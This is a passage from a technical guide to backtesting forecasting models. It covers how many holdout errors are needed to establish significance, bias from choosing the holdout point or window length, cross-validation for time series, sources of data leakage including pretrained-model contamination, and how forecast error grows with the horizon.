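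x(t) = a·x(t−1) + ε(t)

y(t) = b·y(t−1) + g·(η(t) + w·ε(t))

Here ε and η are independent random shocks with mean zero and variance one. The numbers a and b set the serial correlation, or how strongly each error resembles the one before it. Because y contains part of the shock that drives x, the two models' errors are correlated, and w sets how strongly. Scaling y by g gives both series the same true variance. The two models are therefore equally accurate, and any difference in their measured accuracy in a finite sample is due to chance.

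For each combination of settings, Ashley drew a pair of series with T errors each, divided one sample variance by the other, and repeated this up to a million times. He then found the ratio that only 5 percent of the draws exceeded. Since the simulated errors have a true mean of zero, this is in effect a ratio of MSEs. In a real comparison, a ratio above that value is significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that equally accurate models would produce it less than one time in twenty. These are his results for normally distributed shocks:

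| Serial correlation, both models | Correlation between the models' errors | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 40 | T = 80 | T = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.18 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.77 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.22 | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.84 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.31 | 2.04 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.40 |

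Ashley concludes that a 20 percent cut in MSE, which is a ratio of 1.25 between the two models' MSEs, typically needs more than 100 holdout observations to be statistically significant. When the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and no serial correlation, the cut is significant only with 160 observations. With moderate serial correlation as well, even 160 are too few. Eighty are enough only when the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9 and the serial correlation is modest.

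Correlation between the models' errors makes the estimated MSE ratio more precise, because a surprise such as a strike or a cold winter usually raises both MSEs and much of its effect cancels. Serial correlation makes the estimate less precise, because each new error partly repeats the last one. For errors of this type with serial correlation r, T errors carry about as much information on the variance as T(1 − r²)/(1 + r²) independent ones. So 160 errors are equivalent to about 96 independent ones at r = 0.5 and about 17 at r = 0.9.

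Forecasts made several steps ahead from neighboring origins miss many of the same shocks, so their errors are serially correlated even if the model is the best possible one. Ashley also tested a case like this, in which each error depends on the latest three shocks, and reached the same basic conclusions. A holdout long enough to compare models one month ahead may therefore be too short to compare them twelve months ahead.

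When the models' errors are uncorrelated, shocks that produce more extreme values than the normal distribution raise the required ratio at T = 80 from 1.45 to 1.81. When the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the ratio barely changes, from 1.18 to 1.19.

One of two real comparisons in the same paper covers quarterly growth in the Dow Jones stock index over 96 quarters, from 1975 to 1998. A small time-series model had an MSE 8 percent below that of a constant-growth forecast, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.22). Its MSE was 16 percent below that of a no-change forecast, which just missed significance at the 5 percent level (p = 0.06 on the Diebold-Mariano test, a standard test of equal accuracy). The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.83, for which Ashley's simulation puts the required ratio at 1.21. So 96 quarterly errors were barely enough to detect a 15 to 20 percent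 cut in MSE.

The other comparison seems to contradict the table. Two models of American wheat consumption, one using Kansas City prices and the other Chicago prices, had a significant 19 percent difference in MSE over only 16 quarters. Their errors had a correlation of 0.99, so the MSE ratio required for significance was only 1.14. But both models made one huge error, in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the gap shrank to 15 percent, the required ratio rose to 1.26, and the difference was no longer clearly significant. Plotting the errors before testing would have revealed the outlier.

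Ashley regards holdouts much shorter than 40 observations as inadequate, and holdouts of 40 to 80 as workable only if the models' errors are strongly correlated with each other and only mildly correlated over time. On ten years of monthly data, the 20 percent rule gives 24 errors, well below 40. At T = 20, even two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 and no serial correlation need an MSE ratio of 1.41, which is a cut of 29 percent in MSE or 16 percent in RMSE. Testing on many series adds errors quickly, but errors for 5,000 products in the same month provide far less information than 5,000 independent errors.

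### Validation data and test data

The holdout is often used both to choose a model and to report its accuracy, but one set of errors can't do both properly. Suppose ten models each have a true RMSE of 10, and the tester measures each on 24 errors. Each measured RMSE will typically be off by about 14 percent. If the ten results were independent, the lowest would average around 7.8, so reporting it as the winner's accuracy would understate that model's true RMSE. The gap is smaller in practice because real models miss the same surprises, but it grows with the number of models tried.

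Testers usually divide the later data into a validation stretch and a test stretch. With 120 months, a tester might fit the first models on months 1 to 60, roll the origin through months 61 to 90 to compare them, and pick the one with the lowest RMSE. The tester then rolls the origin through months 91 to 120 for the chosen model and a baseline, fitting on all the data up to each origin, including the validation months, and reports only the RMSE from this test stretch. Testers also use the validation stretch to set hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before fitting, such as how many past values a model uses.

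This only works if the tester looks at the test stretch once. A tester who dislikes the result, changes the model and runs the test again is using the test data as validation data. The division also leaves each stretch in the example with at most 30 errors, fewer than Ashley's minimum of 40. With so little data, the tester may have to settle for comparing two or three sensible candidates, where the bias from picking the best is small.

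*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) studies how well the usual methods of splitting the data work for choosing a model, which is a different task from estimating its error. A method that puts every model's RMSE 10 percent too high still ranks the models correctly, but one that is right on average and very noisy may not. A tester can therefore accept some bias in validation in exchange for more forecast errors to average, as long as the bias is about the same for every model.

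### Trying several holdout points

A tester can also try several holdout points and choose the one that gives the most favorable result. Hansen and Timmermann studied whether adding predictors to a linear model improves its forecasts when both the smaller and larger models are refitted on an expanding window. The standard tests assume that the researcher fixed the holdout point before seeing the results.

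Suppose instead that the researcher tries every holdout point between 10 and 90 percent of the sample and reports the most favorable one. If the extra predictor is worthless, a test at the 5 percent level will show an improvement about 15 percent of the time, or nearly 22 percent of the time with five worthless predictors. At the 10 percent level, the rate of false findings rises to between 25 and 38 percent.

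Late holdout points cause most of the excess false findings. Searching only between 80 and 90 percent of the sample is enough to push the rate of false findings above 10 percent, probably because late holdouts overlap less. Moving the holdout point from 10 to 20 percent of the sample keeps nearly all the scored data, so the two tests are almost the same. Moving it from 80 to 90 percent discards half of the scored data, so the second test is effectively a new one.

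Hansen and Timmermann also found that a real improvement is easiest to detect with an early holdout point, because a long holdout provides more evidence. An early holdout point is therefore better on both counts in their setting, although many published studies use a late one. However, their setting favors early holdout points, because a linear regression with a few predictors needs little data and their theory assumes that the relationship between the predictors and the outcome never changes.

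Researchers who search over holdout points can use a proposed corrected threshold. They compute a p-value for every holdout point in the range and take the smallest. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least as favorable as the one observed if the extra predictors were useless. For significance at the 5 percent level, the smallest p-value has to be below 1.3 percent with one extra predictor and below 1.1 percent with two.

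They applied this to monthly returns on the S&P 500 stock index from 1926 to 2010. One model predicted returns from the default spread, the gap between the interest rates on riskier and safer corporate bonds, and the other used the historical average return as its forecast. The default spread appeared to help when the holdout began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, with p-values below 0.05 to 0.10, but not when it began earlier or later. The smallest p-value was 0.034, which would normally count as significant, but the correction raised it above 0.10.

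A model based on the dividend yield (dividends divided by the share price) did much better. Its smallest p-value was below 0.001, so it was still significant after the correction. A model that added information from 131 economic series to a simple forecast of American inflation looked useful when the holdout started after 1979, but its smallest p-value, about 0.02, was no longer significant at the 5 percent level after the correction.

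The length of the training window raises the same problem. Scoring can only start after the R observations used to train the first model, so choosing R also chooses the holdout point. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) lists the windows used in well-known studies of exchange rates, which range from 93 to 216 observations for monthly data and from 42 to 104 for quarterly data. Most studies report a single length. A researcher who tried several and reported the best would find improvements too often, and one who tried only one might miss an improvement that a different length would have shown.

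Rossi and Inoue propose running the comparison at every window length in a range and judging the results together. At each length R, the researcher calculates the average difference between the two models' losses, such as their squared errors, and divides it by an estimate of its sampling error. The researcher then compares either the largest or the average of these statistics with critical values derived for that test. Using the largest accounts for the possibility that a researcher reports only the best result found, while the average suits a researcher who doesn't know which length is right. Rossi and Inoue recommend a range from 15 to 85 percent of the sample, partly to keep researchers from choosing whichever range gives the best result.

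Rossi and Inoue's tests work with rolling and expanding training windows and with many kinds of models, whereas Hansen and Timmermann's test covers only an expanding window and two models where the larger contains the smaller. But Rossi and Inoue's tests still assume that, if the two models are equally accurate, the data are stationary (their statistical properties do not change over time). When applied to exchange rates, the tests strengthened the evidence that economic models improve on earlier benchmarks, often because of gains at short window lengths that testing a single length could have missed.

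Most business forecasters will not run either procedure. They can get much of the benefit by writing down the holdout point before seeing any scores, then checking whether the models keep the same ranking when that point is moved a season or two earlier or later.

### Whether the test must respect time order

All of this assumes that forecasts are scored on data later than the data used for fitting. Some statisticians think this requirement is unnecessarily strict. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation splits the data randomly into k parts and tests on each in turn, so every observation is scored and every fit uses most of the data. There is no holdout point and so no trade-off, but the model trains on some data from after the values it predicts.

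Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, defend k-fold for purely autoregressive models, which predict the next value from only the last few values. For a model that uses two past values, each row of data holds y(t−1), y(t) and the value to predict, y(t+1). If the model captures all the dependence between rows, its error in predicting y(t+1) is noise unrelated to the noise in any other row. A row from 2015 is then as fair a test as a row from 2025, whichever rows the model was trained on. The defense depends on the errors being uncorrelated. If the model uses two past values when the series needs five, the errors of neighboring rows are related, the training rows contain information about the errors in the test rows, and k-fold makes the model look too accurate.

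Testers can check this condition with the Ljung-Box test, which looks for correlation left over in the errors. *CVar {forecast}*, by Caceres and Hyndman, documents an R function that runs k-fold on autoregressive models and applies this test. If the test finds correlation, Hewamalage and colleagues suggest adding more past values to the model, since it has missed information it could have used. K-fold is unsuitable for exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks because they carry a running state through the series and cannot easily skip the held-out stretches.

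In simulations of 200-value series, Bergmeir and colleagues found k-fold more accurate than a single holdout at the end of the series, provided the model was correctly specified. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) object that this comparison is unfair because k-fold averages several error estimates, while the holdout gives only one, from a single origin. They also object that the earlier tests used stationary series, most of them artificial.

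They therefore compared 11 methods on 62 real series. For each series they set aside the last 30 percent and used each method to estimate a model's RMSE from the first 70 percent. They then refitted the model on all of that 70 percent and measured its true RMSE on the last 30 percent. The best method on average was a repeated holdout. It picks ten random origins and, for each, trains on the preceding stretch (60 percent of the available data) and tests on the next 10 percent.

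On the 31 series that a statistical test judged stationary, ordinary k-fold ranked first and the repeated holdout second. On the other 31, k-fold was among the worst, and the single and repeated holdouts were the best. K-fold methods generally underestimated the error. Methods that kept the time order tended to overestimate it, probably in part because they fit on less data than the final model does. Cerqueira and colleagues also tested the common argument that k-fold is especially useful for short series. They varied the length of artificial series from 100 to 3,000 values, which had no noticeable effect on how well the methods did.

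Hewamalage and colleagues criticize the models in this study, a rule-based regression, a random forest and a linear model, because none of them handled non-stationarity explicitly. A random forest averages values from its training data, so it cannot forecast sales above the highest level in that data, and it will fail on a growing series however the tester splits the data. Hewamalage and colleagues argue that the forecaster should first deal with the non-stationarity, for example by removing a steady trend or seasonal pattern, or by modeling the changes from one period to the next. If what remains is stationary and the model is purely autoregressive, k-fold is valid again.

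The criticism is fair, but it doesn't overturn the result. Hewamalage and colleagues do not rerun the comparison with better-prepared data, and many forecasters feed raw series to random forests much as Cerqueira and colleagues did. Forecasters also can't always tell whether a transformation has made a series stationary. For series whose level or variability drifts, the evidence favors testing in time order and from several origins, and Hewamalage and colleagues recommend the same when a series is long enough. K-fold is better for a short, stable series forecast with an autoregressive model that passes the check for leftover correlation. If a sudden structural break unlike anything in the past data occurs, every method, including a rolling-origin test, will underestimate the error.

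For forecasts several steps ahead, the case for k-fold is weaker than this debate suggests. Cerqueira and colleagues scored only one-step forecasts. Beyond one step, as Ashley's work assumes, even the best possible model has correlated errors, so a model that predicts twelve months ahead directly doesn't meet the condition used to justify k-fold. Some versions of cross-validation remove the rows next to each test row from the training data, which reduces the problem but leaves less data to fit. A forecaster with a short series can still use k-fold on one-step forecasts to choose how many past values the model should use, and keep the last stretch of data for a rolling-origin test at every horizon.

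## Keeping later information out of the backtest

Testing in time order keeps later values of a series out of the training window, but later information can still reach a model in other ways. In a fair backtest, the method may use only the information that was available at each origin. Any use of later information is called leakage, and it usually makes the measured RMSE too low.

Later information often enters a backtest because every figure has two dates, the date it describes and the date a forecaster could first have known it. A company may not have its March sales total until 10 April, for example. Splitting the data by the date described is safe only when the two dates are the same.

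### Preprocessing the whole series

Forecasters often rescale a series, smooth it or split it into components before fitting a model. If they do this once, on the whole series, information from the holdout gets into the training data. Suppose a tester rescales the nine-value example so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. The largest value is the last one, 30, so the 23 at origin 6 becomes 0.46. If the tester used only the data up to origin 6, the 23 would be the largest value and would become 1, so the 0.46 contains information about the much higher value still to come.

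Hewamalage and colleagues measured a stronger leak of this kind on a simulated random walk. They used empirical mode decomposition, which splits a series into oscillating components, from fast to slow, and a remainder. They forecast each component with a random forest and the remainder with ARIMA, a standard statistical model. With 50 origins and a horizon of 20 steps, the test covered 1,000 steps. They compared decomposing the whole series once, which leaks later values into the training data, with decomposing only the training data at each origin.

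| Method | RMSE | p-value of the difference from naive |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.46 | – |
| Decomposition with leak | 3.12 | 0.067 |
| Decomposition without leak | 5.65 | 0.000002 |

With the leak, the model appeared to beat the naive forecast, which nothing could beat on this series except by luck. Without it, the same model's RMSE was 63 percent higher than the naive forecast's. The leak helps because a slow component is a smooth curve whose path near the origin depends on the values on both sides, so it already bends toward where the series goes next. The leaking model's advantage over the naive forecast narrowly misses statistical significance, and the test used a single series, so luck may explain some of it. But the leak cut the model's RMSE by 45 percent.

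Repeating every preprocessing step at each origin, using only the data in that origin's training window, keeps later information out of the backtest. These steps include computing any summary features of the series that the model takes as inputs. The repetition can add a lot of computing time.

### Series that reveal each other's future

A global model learns from many series, so the training data from one series can reveal the future of another. In the M3 and M4 competitions, the series do not all end on the same date. If a tester holds back the last 18 months of each, the training data for one series may cover the test months of another. A recession in those months would affect both series. Hewamalage and colleagues note that series in business use are usually aligned, so the problem mostly affects collections like these. Cutting all series at the same calendar date prevents it.

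In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid. The model had to forecast metro ridership, which it had never trained on. Its MAE on the metro was 439 when the bus, road and train series stopped as the test period began, and 248, or 43 percent lower, when those series continued through the test period.

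Nearly all the training series in Madrid moved with the metro, so this was close to a worst case. Meyer and colleagues therefore tested a case in which few of the training series were closely related to the target. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, seven of them stock indices, to forecast the S&P 500 through the crash of early 2020. When the seven indices ended in December 2019, the MAE up to 1 May averaged about 217. When the indices ran through 2020, it averaged about 190, and the leaking model did better in eight of ten training runs. After 1 May the two models were equally accurate, which suggests that the advantage came from having the crash in the training data.

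### Inputs known only afterwards

Many models use covariates, other variables that help to predict the series, such as weather or prices. A backtest can easily supply their actual values from after the origin, which a forecaster would not have had. Gondal, Qudous and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable PM2.5 Forecasting for Urban Air Quality*, did this openly. They gave their models the actual future levels of four gases when forecasting fine particles (PM2.5) in Beijing for each hour of the following week, from 23 weekly origins. They also ran controls with other inputs. These are the RMSEs, in micrograms per cubic metre, for two models fitted once: SARIMAX, a seasonal statistical model, and Prophet, which adds up a trend, seasonal patterns and the effects of the inputs.

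| Future inputs supplied | SARIMAX | Prophet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 173.5 | 190.4 |
| Actual levels of four gases | 47.0 | 57.6 |
| The gases, PM10 and four other variables | failed to fit | 27.6 |

PM10 includes PM2.5 as well as larger particles, and the two had a correlation of 0.992 in the training data. A model given next Tuesday's PM10 therefore has almost all the information it needs to predict next Tuesday's PM2.5. Gondal and colleagues state that they have not tested how well the models would do with forecast gases. Their design tests how well a model converts correct inputs into a forecast, so the RMSE of 47 is weak evidence of accuracy in use. The controls without inputs used settings chosen for models with inputs, so better tuning might narrow the gap somewhat.

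To estimate accuracy in use, the tester needs the weather or gas forecasts that were available at each origin, not the later observations. Holidays are safe to use, as are prices and promotions the company had already fixed. Timing within the day also matters. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses statistics for the whole current day. It can't be run before midnight, so staff who work from nine to five can only use it as a same-day model.

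### Data revised after publication

Statistical agencies revise past figures for GDP, employment and, to a lesser degree, inflation. A vintage is the whole series as it stood on a particular date. Suppose an agency first reported growth of 2 percent for one quarter, later revised it to 1 percent, and growth in the next quarter was also 1 percent. A naive forecast made at the time would have repeated the 2 percent and been one point too high. A backtest on today's vintage would start from the revised 1 percent and show no error. Interest and exchange rates don't have this problem because nobody revises them.

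Clark and McCracken describe three ways to deal with revisions. Most researchers ignore them and use the latest vintage, which tests whether a model would have worked if today's data had existed then. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger proposed training on the first published value for each period. The newest figure at any origin is a first release, so the model is trained on the same kind of number it will use to forecast. The third and most realistic way is to use the full vintage available at each origin. Clark and McCracken cite several studies in which models' predictive ability was very different on real-time vintages than on final data.

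A real-time test must also account for publication delays. The first estimate of American GDP for a quarter appears about a month after the quarter ends, so a forecaster on 31 March does not yet have the first-quarter figure. The Bureau of Economic Analysis revises that estimate over the next two months, and the tester should decide in advance which release to score against. The Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis publish earlier versions of American economic data. A company whose sales figures change after returns and late invoices must save its own dated copies.

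### Errors that are not yet complete

Some methods correct new forecasts using the errors of recent ones. *TEFL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) added such a correction to neural networks and reduced MAE by 5 to 10 percent on average across ten datasets. Errors are known only after the outcomes are observed, so at origin t the forecaster can score the full path of H forecasts only for those made at t − H or earlier. With H = 4 and an origin of 8, the path from time 4 is complete, the path from time 5 lacks its last error, and the path from time 7 has only its first.

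In the nine-value example, where H is 3, a forecaster at origin 6 knows only two of the three errors from origin 4. The third depends on the value at time 7, which is the first value to be forecast from origin 6, so a correction that averages the whole row uses information from the future. The mistake is easy to make because backtesting software usually stores complete rows. Huang and colleagues avoid it by using only the errors from exactly H steps earlier. Gondal and colleagues, who also corrected their forecasts, moved the origin by a full horizon each time, so the previous week's errors were all known.

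Training data must also stop at the forecast origin. A model that directly predicts h steps ahead learns from pairs of inputs at one date and the outcome h steps later. At origin t, the last usable pair has its inputs at t − h.

### Pretrained models

Pretrained forecasting models such as Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Moirai learn once from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training (zero-shot forecasting). Rolling the origin can't prevent later information from leaking into their forecasts, because their parameters are the same at every origin and may reflect data from after the last one.

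Shchur and colleagues distinguish two forms of leakage in fev-bench. In the first, the model trained on the test values, which directly inflates its accuracy. In the second, it trained only on the earlier part of the same series, so its score no longer shows how it would do on unfamiliar series.

The benchmark relies on developers to report whether their models were trained on any part of each dataset. They reported an overlap on 28 percent of the tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10 percent for TimesFM-2.5 and none for Chronos-2. On the affected tasks, fev-bench replaces the model's score with that of Chronos-Bolt, the strongest model without any overlap when the benchmark came out. Dropping these tasks only for the affected model would mean comparing models on different tasks, and dropping them for every model would shrink the benchmark as models with new overlaps were added. Developers of two entries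 on another benchmark, GIFT-Eval, also declared that test data had leaked, so *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026), a paper on periodic series, excluded those entries.

Self-reporting only works if developers know what they trained on, which can be hard to tell because one set of electricity data circulates under three names and some datasets are rescaled parts of others. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through 22 pretrained models and found that 94 percent had appeared in at least one model's training. Definitions of overlap also differ. fev-bench does not count training on the same data at a different frequency, such as daily totals of an hourly series, but Meyer and colleagues would count it as leakage. Their definition is better when the training data cover the test period, because a day's total determines the average of its hourly values.

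One response is to test on datasets that developers are unlikely to have used. *It's TIME* (2026) introduces the TIME benchmark, which has 98 tasks from 50 fresh datasets. It leaves out ETTh1 and similar series. *Toto 2.0* (2026), a paper on a family of pretrained models, points out that these have been in training collections for years. But nothing stops developers of future models from training on TIME, so Shchur and colleagues argue that it too depends on self-reporting.

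A stricter approach, which *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends, is to score only dates after the end of the model's training data. Meyer and colleagues would start the test after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. A date cutoff also prevents leakage through related series, which using a new dataset that covers old dates does not prevent. The disadvantage is that the holdout is short and has to move forward with each new model.

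### Detecting contamination and measuring its effect

An automatic detector would have to infer from a model's behavior whether a series was in its training data. *TSFMAudit* (2026) does this by briefly training the model on a dataset and observing how it adapts. On the 50 TIME datasets, which are newer than the four models tested, it wrongly flagged no datasets for two models, 4 percent for Chronos and 8 percent for an early version of Moirai. This test measures false alarms but not how many real cases the method would miss.

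In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) tested contamination detectors on known cases. Chronos's published training files contain daily rainfall from some American gauges but not from others in the same network. They matched 299 stretches to the files value by value and compared them with 300 stretches from the other gauges over the same years. Four detectors based on the model's errors did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. The same detectors worked almost perfectly on copies that they had planted in extra training data and shown to the model 320 times.

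They also measured how much the contamination helped, using cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives more probability to what happened. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. Five models that had apparently never seen either set of gauges also did worse on those, so rainfall there is probably harder to forecast. After adjusting for this difficulty, any benefit from training on the gauges was at most about 5 to 6 percent of cross-entropy, but the study was small and could reliably detect only a benefit of 11.5 percent or more.

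The tests with planted copies suggest why the benefit was small. A copy had a detectable effect after a model had trained on it 8 to 80 times, depending on the model, but Moirai showed no effect after 320. Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos's original training included each day of the rainfall records only about once. TimesFM also forecast a series better after training on near-copies or blends of it, without the series itself, so related series may be a bigger risk for this model.

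Other evidence points to larger effects. When researchers retrained Moirai without the data that overlapped with their benchmark, its scores got worse on most of the affected datasets, especially at long horizons. Meyer and colleagues cite cases in which overlap improved test scores by over 50 percent. The effect probably depends on how often the data appeared in training and how closely the series are related, so finding little effect in one model is weak evidence about another. Even a 5 percent benefit could change the ranking of models whose scores differ by 1 or 2 percent.

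### Checks that catch leakage

The most direct check is to pick an origin, replace every later value with an absurd one, and rerun the whole program, including the preprocessing. The forecasts from that origin should not change. Gondal and colleagues ran a narrower version, in which they shifted the placeholders their program had filled in for missing future gas readings. A shift of ten standard deviations left every scored forecast unchanged. This check can't detect later information that entered through data revisions, because it is already in the values dated before the origin. To find it, the tester has to compare each input's publication date with the origin.

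A tester can also run the same program on many simulated random walks. A method can beat the naive forecast on one walk by luck, but if it clearly does so over many, it is using future data. After deployment, the tester can save each forecast before the outcome is known and compare the live RMSE with the backtest RMSE. If the model's RMSE rises sharply while the naive forecast's stays about the same, leakage is a likely cause, though the series may also have changed in a way that hurts only the model.

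The checks on the program cannot detect what a pretrained model learned earlier. The tester can compare the model's accuracy before and after the end of its training data, but needs a control because the two periods may not be equally hard to forecast. In the rainfall study, recent data were easier to forecast than older data, and the gap was about twice the difference that the researchers were trying to measure. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* includes such a control. Its test period starts before and ends after June 2024, when the training data of two language models end. The accuracy of two time-series models, whose training data included neither part of the test period, changed by less than 2 percent between the two parts, so a much larger drop for a language model would suggest contamination.

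## Short, mid and long horizons

Even in a backtest with no leakage, RMSE usually rises with the horizon, because a forecaster knows more about next week than next year. How fast it rises and whether it levels off depend on the series.

### How error grows

On a random walk, the naive forecast has an expected MSE of hσ² at horizon h, so its expected RMSE is σ√h. This RMSE doubles from horizon 1 to horizon 4, doubles again by horizon 16, and keeps growing as the horizon lengthens.

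Many series instead drift back toward a long-run average. The simplest model of this is a first-order autoregression. With y measured as the distance from the average and a coefficient of 0.8, it is

y(t+1) = 0.8·y(t) + ε(t+1)

If the series is now 10 above its average, the best forecasts for the next three steps are 8, 6.4 and 5.12 above it. Shocks fade at the same rate, so a shock that arrives k steps before the target date adds only 0.8^k of its size to the error. The expected squared error is therefore

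MSE(h) = σ²(1 + 0.8² + 0.8⁴ + … + 0.8^(2h−2))

The sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.78, so the RMSE levels off near 1.67σ. This is also the standard deviation of the series, which is the RMSE of always forecasting the average. Here are the expected RMSEs in units of σ:

| Horizon | Random walk, naive forecast | Autoregression, best forecast | Autoregression, naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
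| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.43 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.81 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 1.66 | 2.27 |
| 24 | 4.90 | 1.67 | 2.35 |

The last column matters for choosing a baseline. On the autoregression, the naive forecast is more accurate than the series average up to three steps ahead and less accurate from four steps on. A model can therefore look increasingly good against the naive forecast at long horizons just because its forecasts move toward the average. A tester should compute both baselines and compare the model with the better one at each horizon.

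Measured errors change much less smoothly across horizons than these formulas imply. In the nine-value example, the naive forecast's RMSE is 1.41 at horizon 1, 1.91 at horizon 2 and 4.55 at horizon 3. For a random walk with an RMSE of 1.41 at horizon 1, the RMSE at horizon 3 would be only about 2.45. The excess comes from the final jump to 30. Without that one error, the RMSE at horizon 3 would be 2.55.

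Error does not have to grow at every step. If each month equals the same month a year earlier plus a shock with standard deviation σ, the seasonal naive forecast has an expected RMSE of σ at horizons 1 to 12 and σ√2 at horizons 13 to 24. Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations*, note that error may also not grow steadily if the size of the shocks changes over time or the model's parameters are estimated from limited data.

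### The limiting horizon

Forecasting further ahead adds nothing once a forecast is no better than the series' average. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) define the maximum forecast horizon as the last horizon before the expected squared error reaches the variance of the series. They test each horizon in turn, starting at 1, and stop at the first one where they can't show that the forecast beats the average.

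The autoregression above has no such limit in theory, because today's value always helps a little to predict future values. The best forecast's MSE is below the variance of the series by a share of 0.8^(2h), which is 64 percent at one step, 17 percent at four and 0.5 percent at twelve. In practice, the limit is where the gain becomes too small to detect. Breitung and Knüppel suggest that the number of scored forecasts times this share should be at least 10. For the autoregression, that takes about 60 forecasts at four steps ahead and more than 2,000 at twelve.

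They applied their tests to quarterly forecasts from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters. The data cover seven countries and the euro area, up to six quarters ahead, with at most 79 quarters from 1996 to 2016. One test compares squared errors directly. The other regresses the outcomes on the forecasts and checks whether higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. These are the median limits across countries, in quarters:

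| Variable | Squared-error test | Regression test |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth on the previous quarter | 1.5 | 2 |
| Consumer price inflation on the previous year | 3 | 3 |
| Private consumption growth on the previous quarter | 0.5 | 3 |
| Change in the three-month interest rate | 2 | 2 |

The inflation result is weaker than it looks. An inflation rate over the past year includes quarters that have already happened, so forecasts a few quarters ahead beat the average almost automatically. Breitung and Knüppel expected a limit of at least three quarters for this reason alone, and they found three. In 2016 the survey's longer-range forecasts of American inflation settled at about 2.3 percent, almost exactly the period average of 2.27 percent.

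How far ahead forecasts remain informative depends on the method and on what it forecasts. An earlier study cited by Breitung and Knüppel found that forecasts of quarter-on-quarter GDP growth in Canada and the United States were barely informative beyond one quarter, while the limit for year-on-year growth was about four quarters. Advance knowledge also extends the limit. Breitung and Knüppel found that Japanese inflation forecasts were informative at all six horizons when they included the quarters around large, pre-announced changes in the sales tax. A better model might also extend the limit, and a small sample will make it look shorter than it is.

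A backtest can include the same comparison, but it should use the average of the data up to each origin. Breitung and Knüppel used the average over the evaluation period, which no forecaster could have known in advance. For a series with no stable average, such as a random walk, the comparison has to use changes instead of levels.

### What counts as short, mid or long

Which horizons count as short, mid or long depends on the data and the decision the forecast supports. For example, twelve steps cover a year of monthly data and half a day of hourly data.

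Research on "long-term forecasting" with neural networks mostly uses horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, trace this convention to the Informer model, whose developers set a common test procedure that later papers copied. The same step counts cover very different lengths of time:

| Data | Time between values | Longest horizon | In calendar time |
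|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (electricity transformers) | 1 hour | 720 steps | 30 days |
| Weather | 10 minutes | 720 steps | 5 days |
| Exchange rates | 1 trading day | 720 steps | about 2¾ years |
| Second-hand electronics prices | 1 day | 365 steps | 1 year |
| Consensus Economics survey | 1 quarter | 6 steps | 1½ years |

The electronics data come from *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026), which tests horizons of 1, 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compares Google's pretrained TimesFM-3 with classical models on simulated series. Its main design forecasts 12 steps, and it treats 48 as a longer horizon. The shortest horizon conventionally used for neural networks is 96 steps, twice that length.

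The length of a horizon is better judged by the number of seasonal cycles it covers than by the number of steps. With hourly electricity data, 720 steps cover thirty daily cycles, so a model that has learned the daily pattern can stay accurate throughout. Exchange rates have no obvious cycle to learn, and each additional step adds another shock to the forecast error.

The choice of horizons to report should depend on the decisions the forecasts support. A shop might schedule staff one week ahead, order stock eight weeks ahead and set a budget a year ahead. The useful backtest results are then the RMSEs at those three horizons, and the labels short, mid and long are optional. A report that uses the labels should define each in steps and in calendar time, and the tester should fix the ranges before seeing the scores.

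### Scoring the whole path or only its last step

"RMSE at a horizon of 12" can mean either the RMSE over all twelve steps from each origin (a path score) or the RMSE at the twelfth step alone (an endpoint score). In the nine-value example with H = 3, the path score over the three origins is 2.96 and the endpoint score is 4.55.

For the naive forecast of a random walk, the endpoint MSE is Hσ². The path MSE is the average of σ², 2σ², …, Hσ², which is σ²(H + 1)/2. The ratio of the endpoint RMSE to the path RMSE is therefore

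√(2H / (H + 1))

This ratio of endpoint RMSE to path RMSE is 1.22 for H = 3, 1.36 for H = 12 and close to √2 (1.41) for long horizons. At long horizons, a reader who compares one paper's path score with another's endpoint score could see a difference of about 40 percent between identical forecasts.

The ratio also depends on the type of series. For the autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8, it is only 1.08 at H = 12, and it approaches 1 as H grows because the error is nearly the same at most steps. If a series falls by the same amount each step, the naive forecast's error grows in proportion to h, and the ratio approaches √3, or about 1.73.

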